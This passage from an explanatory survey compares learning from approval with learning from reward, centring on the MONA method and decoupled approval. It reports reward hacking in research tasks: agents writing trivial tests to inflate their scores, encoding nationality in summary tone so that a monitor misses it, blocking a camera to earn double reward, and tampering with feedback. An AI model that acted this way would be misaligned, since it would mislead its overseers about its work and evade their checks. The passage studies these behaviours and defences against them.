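| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

With the same amount of training, step rewards led by ten percentage points. Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference in final answers on the same kind of problem, but their model was 140 times larger. A small model that seldom reaches an answer on its own probably gains more from dense feedback, which would fit the advice of Xu and colleagues. The step rewards also drew on the whole reference solution, so they gave the program more information as well as more frequent feedback.

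Accuracy didn't fall steadily as the weight on steps decreased. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflict in the 10% mixture, though differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

Their summary claims that step rewards also improved the reasoning, but their figures contradict this. On a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the solutions from the model trained purely on steps were logically sound, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers. The step-trained model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves, even though the reward penalized excessive length. The program that judged the steps checked each calculation separately, not whether the calculations belonged together. When the answer counted for 10% of the reward, 60% of solutions were sound.

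### How good does a judge of steps have to be?

Judging steps requires high accuracy because errors add up over a solution. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write software tests, people checked 450 automatic step labels and corrected 46 of them, or 10.2%. If errors at that rate were independent, all the labels in a ten-step solution would be right only 34% of the time. Consistent errors would do more harm than random ones, as with AI judges of whole answers.

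Some steps are also much harder to judge than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model to search for information and answer questions, using step labels from another model. The researchers checked 50 attempts by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. They also had a frontier model check the labels. Its agreement with them, measured by κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The last figure is uncertain because few of the steps in this check were reasoning steps, but people might well disagree too about whether a thought adds anything useful.

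*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes having programs check the steps by rules, to give dense feedback without a learned judge. The rules come from the input and output types that each step declares. It is hard to get a step with the wrong form past such a check, but the check presumably can't detect whether the step was a good idea.

### Whether the judge has to be a person

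None of the experiments that measured a gain in training speed used human judges.

| Study | Judge of the steps | What step-level feedback improved |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | People | Reasoning, but hardly final answers |
| Lightman and colleagues | People, then a model | Selection among finished solutions |
| Setlur and colleagues | Model that predicts progress | Training iterations, 5 to 6 times fewer |
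| Thinking Machines Lab | Model already trained on the task | Training updates, 7 to 10 times fewer |
| Palandye and colleagues | Program with reference solutions | Accuracy after equal training |

The automatic judges also had advantages that people often lack. They had access to the right answers, could try a step hundreds of times, or had already learned the task. A person with the same knowledge could in principle give the same feedback, but not on every token of millions of solutions.

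How much human time step-level feedback adds depends on whether a program can check the answer. If it can, outcome feedback needs no human judgments during training, so every step label is extra work. If it can't, a person has to read the solution to decide whether it is right. Lightman and colleagues point out that this amounts to looking for the first mistake, so the person can mark where it is with almost no extra work. In the earlier example, where 95% of solutions were wrong, marking the first mistake would convey 12 times as much information for the same reading.

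## When does approval hold a learner back?

Approval holds a learner back when the judge can't see why a good action is good. It also misleads the learner when the judge makes systematic mistakes, and collecting more of her judgments doesn't fix this.

### How far ahead the judge can see

An agent that learns only from approval of its next step has no incentive to learn a plan whose value the judge can't see. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Go match between AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. A human judge would have marked it down. An agent that learns from wins and losses can discover such a move, because the rules of Go score a finished game correctly.

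An agent trained on approval can still play better than the judge. Suppose the judge would choose each of her own moves in the five-square corridor by tossing a coin, and bases her approval of a move on how well she would do after it. Moving right then gets more approval on every square, so an agent that follows her approval always reaches the door, whereas she would reach it from square 2 only half the time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on such approval always does at least as well as the judge would.

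The agent improves on the judge by one step of foresight at each choice. In Go, that would probably not have been enough to find AlphaGo's Move 37. The judge could base her next round of approval on the improved agent's play, but she would then have to know how well that agent plays. Once she can't predict this, she has to watch its games to the end, and the agent is learning from outcomes again.

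### How MONA works

This limit is a deliberate tradeoff for safety in MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The score in Go measures exactly what the designers want, but most rewards don't. When an agent earns a high reward with a strategy nobody understands, the strategy may be brilliant, or it may be reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers don't want. MONA is meant to keep the agent to strategies the judge understands, so that it avoids reward hacking even if she couldn't recognise a hack.

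At each step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward for this step + approval of the action,

where the approval is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the sum of later rewards in place of the approval. Under MONA, an action that prepares a hack three steps later gains nothing from the hack unless the judge happens to like the preparation.

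The judge has to predict an action's consequences rather than observe them. She can take as long as she likes, and could even commission a research project. The agent can still gain by fooling her about a single action, so each action has to be small enough for her to evaluate.

### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which a hack takes more than one step. Both kinds of learner received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards also counted towards earlier actions.

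In the programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model scores the tests for correctness, and the agent earns reward for each test its code passes. The ordinary agents learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a program that counts items in a list, for example, an agent could test only the empty list and write code that always returns zero. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward, but MONA's agents wrote code that did better on separate, thorough tests.

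MONA's success here depended partly on the judge. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests slightly, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't test a judge without this tendency. Lindner thought such a judge would still have given the agent no reason to switch to trivial tests, but Filan pointed out that trivial tests are the easiest to write.

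In the loan task, a model summarises an application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. A correct decision scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA's agents averaged about 0.4, and the ordinary agents averaged more.

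The ordinary agents learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One of them described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and MONA's did not. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The researchers later found that agents hid nationality even when a mistake in the code rewarded them for mentioning it, so the penalty can't have been the only cause.

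The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4-by-4 grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and earn nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned this trick, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box.

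These results show that approval can lead to better behaviour than a flawed reward, but they don't show that approval teaches faster. Models gave the feedback in two of the tasks, and the researchers calculated it from an ideal policy in the third, so no person judged anything during training. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may reduce performance and developers can still detect most hacks in other ways.

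### What less informative approval costs

Approval in the two language-model tasks was narrow, but it was enough for both. It assessed the correctness of the tests but not their coverage in one task, and mentions of nationality but not the quality of the summary in the other.

Farquhar and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox. As the noise increased, an agent that looked only one step ahead completed the task less reliably. Counting real rewards over more steps helped, but with too many steps the agent began to hack the task by blocking the camera. Even with very noisy approval, an intermediate number of steps gave good performance without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

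One way to improve the approval is to try an action and see what happens. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as approval of the summary. Hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. AggreVaTe, the imitation method described earlier, also estimates the value of an action by having an expert finish the task. Such feedback is accurate and can make learning fast, but it gives up much of the protection that MONA offers.

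### An independent check

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data released with the original study, then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. Two simple models predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

| Training | Steps | Intended behaviour | Hacking |
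|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | About 1 million | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval | About 1 million | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 1,536 | 11.9% | 0% |

The first two rows come from the released data, so they confirm what the original team recorded but don't repeat its long training runs. In the last row, the agent avoided hacking mostly because it failed at everything, and as Heath notes, such an agent has little opportunity to hack.

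The last run was also about 650 times shorter than the others, so the table can't show how much of the drop to 11.9% came from the weaker judge. Training with exact approval for the same 1,536 steps would help separate the two causes. Heath ran most settings only once, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

When judges make random mistakes, more judgments are needed. As with closely matched options, halving the gap between a judge's accuracy and 50% roughly quadruples the number. Compared with a judge who errs 10% of the time, a tired judge who errs 30% of the time has to give about four times as many judgments, and one who errs 40% of the time about 16 times as many. Giving more judgments may also tire her further. Most of the game studies described so far had sessions of 5 to 30 minutes, so they show little about fatigue.

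Delay also increases the number of signals needed if the program can't match each signal to an action. Suppose a signal refers to one of the agent's last ten moves, each a random choice between left and right, and the program credits all ten. The credit to the other nine moves cancels out only on average, so it takes about 25 signals to establish with 95% confidence which direction the judge prefers. One would have been enough if she had reacted at once. A regular delay can be worse. If an agent alternates between left and right and the judge is always one move late, the program credits every signal to the wrong direction.

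More judgments make a systematic error worse. Suppose that an answer is wrong but looks convincing, so that people prefer it to the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 11 independent judgments will favor the wrong answer about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. More judgments would help if people preferred the right answer 60% of the time, but the agent can't tell the two cases apart from the judgments alone.

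Changing how the agent collects feedback can remove some systematic errors. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can tamper with its feedback. Suppose the agent can either work or press a button that adds 5 to the judge's score. The judge gives 1 for working and 0 for pressing, but the agent sees scores of 1 and 5, so it learns to press.

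One solution is to ask the judge about an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes. If the agent presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 2.5 to the scores for both actions. Working then scores 3.5 and pressing 2.5, so the agent learns to work. In a simulated three-dimensional world, agents trained this way avoided tampering and still did their tasks well. But the method only works if the error affects all actions equally. A judge who favours long answers adds more to some scores than to others, and asking about independently chosen actions won't correct that.

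### How few of the judges were people

Random errors are easy to add to a simulated judge, but human errors are harder to imitate. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Muslimani and Taylor of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences. Fewer than half of the algorithms proposed in that research had been tried with human participants other than their authors. Authors know how their algorithm uses feedback, so they are likely to give it feedback that suits it.

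Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate recordings of two simulated robots, with 100 ratings per robot, and let them choose how many rating classes to use. Their ratings varied in ways that a simulated judge's reward-based ratings do not. The participants used between 4 and 12 classes, some put only a single recording in a class, and they often gave different ratings to recordings that earned nearly the same reward.

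With the R4 method, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. This is encouraging, but R4 uses only the order of the rating classes, so differences in how people use the scale affect it unusually little. The participants also rated a fixed set of recordings, so the test doesn't cover judges who react to an agent as it learns.

Studies with real robots tend to be small too. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of robots that learn from the people they work with. The review included only studies with human participants, and ten of the 20 had fewer than 25. The larger studies didn't recruit the kinds of people who would use the robots. Only one study measured whether people felt safe, and only one measured whether they trusted the robot.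 Eight counted how much feedback people gave, and two checked whether it was correct.

### Who should start the feedback?

Coroiu and colleagues also tested whether the system should ask for feedback or wait for people to offer it. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates for up to 15 minutes while a robot carried crates to and from their station. They indicated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. The system asked 21 of them after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt. The other 23 opened the question themselves whenever they wanted.

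| | System asks | Person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of signals | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive signals | 93% | 78% |
| Negative signals per person (approximate) | 0.6 | 1.2 |

People who chose when to give feedback sent fewer signals than people who were asked on a schedule, but about twice as many complaints. Their signals were also a much closer match to how safe they said they had felt. Weaker evidence suggests that they responded more to how close the robot came to hitting them. A scheduled question can easily miss the moment when something goes wrong, and people who have just seen the robot finish a delivery may be inclined to approve.

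The extra questions caused no detectable increase in mental effort, and each answer took about as long in both groups. The experiment was probably too short to show whether frequent questions become tiring. The wording may also have encouraged positive answers, since the robot always stopped before a collision and had therefore arguably kept "sufficient" distance. The researchers excluded four other participants who gave no feedback. A system that relies on people to volunteer feedback must either learn something from their silence or go without input from some of them.

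No robot learned from these signals, so the experiment doesn't show which method would train one faster. But for an agent that already does most things right, a few well-timed complaints are probably more useful than a larger number of routine approvals.

### Starting on approval and continuing on reward

An agent can learn from approval first and then use reward to correct the judge's mistakes. In the tree with a million leaves, suppose the judge approves a route of 20 turns and is consistently wrong about one of them. An agent that relies only on her approval will never find the reward. If it can also observe the reward, it can try her route and then every route that differs from it by one turn, which takes at most 21 episodes. If she is wrong about two turns, it needs at most 211 episodes, and if she is wrong about three, it needs at most 1,351. A blind search takes about 524,000 episodes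 on average.

The judge's approval brings the agent close enough to the goal to find it with a short search, and the reward then shows which of the turns she approved were wrong. This should work whenever she makes few mistakes and the agent can recognise success. GUIDE is close to this design because its trainer leaves after ten minutes while the game's reward continues. In the Atari game Skiing, Xiao and colleagues got better results with judgments and reward than with judgments alone.

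An agent can also combine reward and approval at every decision. In one version of MONA, the agent adds up real rewards over the next M steps and relies on approval for what comes after. This resembles the earlier method that looks k steps ahead before using an expert's values. A larger M usually helps the agent correct for a poor judge, but Farquhar and colleagues constructed an example in which looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead loses 91, because the better-looking second step leads to a bad ending.

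Coroiu and colleagues found that human feedback alone was not enough to train a robot to the desired standard. Many robotics projects therefore train the robot in simulation first, using trial and error or simulated feedback, and then bring in people to adapt a robot that already works. People spend less time teaching basic skills this way, and they don't have to stand near an untrained machine.

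The order matters for safety if the reward is flawed. In a later test, the MONA team took an agent that already blocked the camera in Camera Dropbox and removed the habit with further MONA training. Switching from approval to a flawed reward could presumably undo good habits, because the agent would again gain from blocking the camera. In Go, where the score is exactly right, the switch carries no such risk and lets the agent find moves its judge would have rejected.
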